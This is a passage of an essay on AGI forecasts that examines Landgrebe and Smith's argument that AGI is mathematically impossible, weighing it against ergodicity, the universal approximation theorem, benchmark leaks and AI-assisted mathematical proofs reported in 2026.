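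The calculation depends on software tasks being a fair guide to other work, which Ramez Naam and others doubt. It also depends on the trend continuing, which the measurements alone can't establish.

### Disputes about how to read history

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and much less about the technology itself. They say three questions divide the two sides: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it; how long a stretch of history, past and future, a forecaster can sensibly deal with; and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

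Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, have long disagreed about whether technological progress is exponential. Kurzweil believes each technology follows an S-shaped curve and a steeper curve takes over as it levels off, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks Kurzweil is looking at the middle of one large S-curve.

Neither side has convinced the other because an exponential curve and an S-curve can fit the same early data almost equally well, yet lead to very different forecasts. On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate at the very start, *N* the current level and *K* the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10 per cent lower than on an exponential curve.

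S-curves and accelerating curves have both misled people. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent. The historian Henry Adams applied the growth law he saw in coal output to human thought, and in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

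The thesis fits the analogies well. Yudkowsky and Brooks both start from the early aeroplane, but Yudkowsky warns that AGI may come as a surprise, while Brooks expects no human-level AI from current methods in a hundred years. The thesis fits less well where people have identified exactly where they disagree. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, differ mainly over how far AI can speed up AI research, which researchers can at least partly test. Fisher and Severini also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI that learns from human examples to do no better than people at work where success is hard to define. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him, because a proof is either right or wrong, but AI's record in management or design could.

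Fisher and Severini say that people who expect a transformation have more to prove than sceptics. They would have to show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over the long term, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. That is too much to ask of someone who expects AGI within ten years, whose forecast requires AI to keep improving for that long but doesn't require all technology to grow exponentially for ever. Sceptics who are sure that AGI won't arrive by then also have something to prove, either that progress will slow down in time or that AGI is much further off than it looks.

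Historical analogies are more persuasive about the effects of believing that AGI is coming. Companies and governments that believe this will race to build it first, and the race makes AGI more likely to come. The Spanish monarchs also paid for Columbus's voyage partly to keep up with the Portuguese, but their rivalry did not change the distance to Asia.

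## The argument that AGI is mathematically impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build AGI because mathematics rules it out, which is the strongest sense of "impossible". They don't rely on broken promises or on a comparison with an earlier technology. Because their claim is mathematical, the history of aeroplanes can't show whether they are right.

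Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) points out. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the same thesis against objections and the progress made since 2022. By AGI they mean a machine that handles the problems of the human world, not only intellectual work, about as well as people do.

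### From complex systems to no AGI

Their argument has five steps.

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system: a living person in natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that what has happened so far is not a fair sample of what can happen.
3. So nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
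5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" as a technical term for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, and whose parts keep changing how they affect each other. They contrast it with what they call a logic system, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations.

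They accept that people can model parts of a complex system, and they count language models as partial models of this kind, but they think nobody can model everything the system does. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical or that computers are too slow.

### A gamble with two averages

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die a thousand times and rolling a thousand dice once both give an average of about 3.5.

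Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round is equally likely to multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as he loses keeps 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of his money for each win and loss, so he loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

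Suppose four players start with £100 each, play two rounds and get the four possible sequences of results. They end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, but a few players hold nearly all the money. The typical player has 52 pence, and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead.

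Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning has a similar problem. A developer trains a program by reducing its average error on *n* past examples:

training error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

A program's training error predicts its error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so according to this argument the new cases never come from the same distribution, and a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error in the future.

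Landgrebe and Smith are right that a program has no guarantee of success. But it may still succeed, and the third step of their argument requires that it can't. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they mostly manage. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Their answer describes what a machine would have to do, but it doesn't show that no machine can do it.

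The gamble is also an awkward example for them because it is non-ergodic yet very easy to model, since two numbers and a coin describe it completely. They concede that it is simple but say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems because those lack recurring patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, not on non-ergodicity. Human behaviour has many recurring patterns, from grammar to rush hours, and nobody has proved how many a machine would need.

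### Neural networks and simulated brains

In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network should be able to reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith have three replies. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers a bounded set of inputs, but new kinds of input keep appearing in the world. It also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that one exists. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as proof that AGI is possible, but not reasons to think AGI is impossible, since training may find a good enough network even without a theorem that guarantees it.

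Another objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain seems to be such a system, so a computer should be able to do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that nobody can obtain the information a simulation would need. It would have to include the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

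That argument is strong against a plan to copy a particular person atom by atom, but weaker against AGI in general, because a machine wouldn't have to match any particular person.

Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a living chemist also follows only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. If a simulated chemist did a real chemist's job equally well, it wouldn't matter what else the simulation failed to forecast.

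### Whether the machine has to copy a brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in the book: that no mathematics now known can model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. He thinks the book's evidence supports only the weaker claim, although its conclusion needs the stronger one.

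The book argues that modelling complex systems would take a bigger mathematical advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled such an advance out. Rapaport identifies these physicists as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and objects that their opinion is not a proof. He is right, though it may still be some evidence.

Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. People drive cars, hold conversations and run businesses with a very incomplete understanding of the world, and they make mistakes. An AGI would only have to perform within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody can model even how a parrot copes with a new situation. But if perfection isn't required, the dispute is about how good a partial model can get. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and meteorologists forecast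 tomorrow's weather quite well even though they can't forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

The argument is weakest in the move from the fourth step to the fifth. A computer runs a model, but the model need not be of a brain. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by modeling chess, without modeling Kasparov. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that a ladder is the only way to the Moon and that no ladder is long enough. Rodney Brooks uses the same analogy to argue that today's AI won't reach human-level intelligence, so the analogy alone proves little.

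Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole human system, because drugs and psychiatric illness do serious harm by disturbing only part of it. A bird can't fly with a broken wing either, but that doesn't mean an aeroplane needs feathers. Their evidence is about how brains work, and it doesn't show that a machine would need the same system to be intelligent.

Fluids are a good test of this point. According to Rapaport, the book describes turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and says that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. In August 2026, mathematicians working with Anthropic's language models proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking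 language. The proof doesn't let anyone predict the flow of a turbulent river, but the mathematicians didn't need to do that, and the language models could help without containing a model of a mathematician's brain.

### Dialogue as a test

An earlier version of the argument is easier to check because it concerns only one ability, holding a conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it. Since an AGI would have to hold conversations, they concluded that AGI is impossible.

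They described three hurdles they considered insurmountable. Dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, partly because a remark may depend on something said much earlier or on a memory that only one speaker has. It also varies too much for anyone to collect enough examples to train a machine. And much of what people mean goes unsaid, so a machine can't learn it from the words alone.

One of their examples was "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." A listener has to decide whether a fish or an angler died. They thought that a machine would nearly always lack the context to interpret such a sentence. In the same year, programs scored above 80 per cent on Winograd schemas, which pose this kind of problem.

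They also noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly in the one test related to dialogue. They called it "magical thinking" to expect that a machine would start to use language properly once it had enough storage and computing power. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had much the same design but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it was far better at answering questions.

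They ruled out reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing a high score, because a conversation has no winner and so nothing to score. Developers got around this by asking people to choose the better of two answers, training a second network to predict those choices, and using its predictions as the score. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022.

By September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was discussing his research with OpenAI's GPT-5. When it made a mistake, he explained how he knew it was wrong, and its next reply contained an apology and a better answer. After a few rounds, he found the exchange "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

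Landgrebe and Smith could still say that no machine has passed their full test. They required spoken conversation of any length in which the machine sees the other person, does more than react, and never makes that person adjust to talking to a machine. AI systems can now listen, speak and use a camera, but they mostly wait for people to start, and people often adjust to them.

That defence doesn't make the reasons they gave sound, because the hurdles they described should have stopped machines long before this point. If today's language models contain an adequate model of ordinary conversation, the premise that such a model is impossible is wrong. If language models manage without one, a program doesn't need it, and the inference from models to programs is wrong.

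The 2019 paper was more careful in one place, where it called a model of human intentions "beyond the bounds of what is possible given our current mathematics". This means that nobody knows a method, which is similar to what Simon Newcomb claimed about flight in 1903. The paper's conclusion that there can be no AGI doesn't follow from the lack of a known method.

### Leaked tests and new proofs

Landgrebe and Smith now respond differently to progress in AI, arguing that high test scores prove little because developers train models on text that contains the questions and answers.

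Landgrebe and Smith's best example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs on which the top systems had scored about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that is not public, leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that its tasks are also harder.

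The leaked solutions are a good reason to distrust the scores. The flawed problems support their case less, because some of the tests rejected working repairs, which understates a model's ability.

They predict that tests made of really new material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", though they don't claim that bad tests prove AGI impossible.

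Unsolved mathematical problems are a test of this kind, because no one has a solution to leak. On 6 October 2026, three days before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that one was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to many problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found that OpenAI's proof depended on a new construction unlike the standard ones, and called it "alien craziness".

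The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a clearer case, because experts already understand it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009. It concerns polynomials of degree *d* that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is roughly how much that number tends to change when the bit flips. They conjectured that if the number varies appreciably from one string to another, at least one bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*.

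They cared about this because it limits quantum computers. Someone simulating a quantum algorithm on an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and so on until the remaining bits hardly mattered. For yes-or-no questions about random data, the quantum computer would then have no exponential advantage in how much it has to read.

Researchers proved special cases, and one attempt at a full proof failed in 2019. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof by an AI system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the system finished the proof on the third day. The proof showed that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶.

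Lean accepted the final version of the proof. Style doesn't affect Lean's check, so this also answers another of Landgrebe and Smith's complaints, that AI judges give high marks to long and authoritative-looking answers. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) reports that experts have gone through the proof and that four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an explanation of it.

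Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps by the method taught in schools. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen cut this to about *n*^2.81, and many experts came to believe that the best possible exponent was 2. According to Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The existing literature pointed to 2, so a system that merely repeated its training text would have been more likely to give that answer.

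Landgrebe and Smith might reply that a new proof still resembles old mathematics. It does, but then they would need to explain what "absent from their training material" means beyond "new".

They have a better reply, because their thesis is mainly about open-ended situations, where the rules shift and nobody can be certain whether a response was right. The proofs are strong evidence against their prediction about new material, but they don't show that a machine could handle an open-ended job such as running a school.

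### Impossibility claims that have held

The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would be a good comparison if the two claims of impossibility had similar support. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion. The Academy had some mechanics and a long history of failures to go on. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so its decision is much better supported now than it was then.

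A machine that gave out more energy than it took in would violate the conservation of energy. One that ran forever on heat from its surroundings, with nothing colder to release heat to, would violate the second law of thermodynamics. These laws apply to every machine, including designs nobody has thought of, so a physicist can reject a new one without finding the faulty part. The laws also set exact limits. An engine that takes in heat at an absolute temperature *T*₁ and releases it at *T*₂ can turn at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat into work. For an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is half, whatever the engine is made of.

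Mathematicians can prove some things impossible without any physical evidence. Rapaport's example is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose someone had written a program, H, that could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that uses H to check whether a given program stops when its input is its own code. If H's result is "stops", D runs forever, and if the result is "runs forever", D stops. When D's input is its own code, H's result must be wrong, so H can't exist. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind.

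Lord Kelvin made one denial that has held and another that failed. In 1851 he stated a version of the second law of thermodynamics, that no engine can produce work just by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it. Nobody has found an exception in 175 years. In an 1896 letter, he wrote that he had no faith in any form of flight but ballooning. His reputation was, if anything, greater by then, so it doesn't explain why only the earlier denial held. That denial was a general law covering every possible engine, and physicists and engineers have tested it thoroughly, while the letter didn't appeal to any law.

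A well-tested law can't prove that something is impossible if the law doesn't cover it. Newcomb's scaling law didn't cover the Wrights' design, and the theory that ruled out one-atom-thick crystals didn't cover finite sheets.

By this standard, Landgrebe and Smith's claim has much less support than the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. Thermodynamics is as well tested as any part of physics, but it sets no limit on which jobs a computer can do. Their premise that nobody can adequately model a complex system doesn't include an exact limit like the one thermodynamics sets for engines, so it doesn't rule out a model good enough to do a lawyer's work. Their argument also covers only machines that depend on a model of human intelligence, and AGI might not depend on one.

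Kelvin was wrong about aeroplanes, but that has no bearing on whether complex systems resist modelling or whether intelligence requires such a model. Quoting his letter therefore doesn't dispute any of the five steps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

Landgrebe and Smith's premises need direct tests. They suggest a sensible one, which is to test machines on material that developers have held back and to keep renewing it so that nobody can train for the test. AI systems have already passed something close to this in mathematics. A harder test would put an AI system in charge of a changing organisation for a year and have experienced managers compare its decisions with those of a person in a similar post. If AI systems kept failing that test however much they improved elsewhere, Landgrebe and Smith would have much better evidence than they have now, though not a proof.
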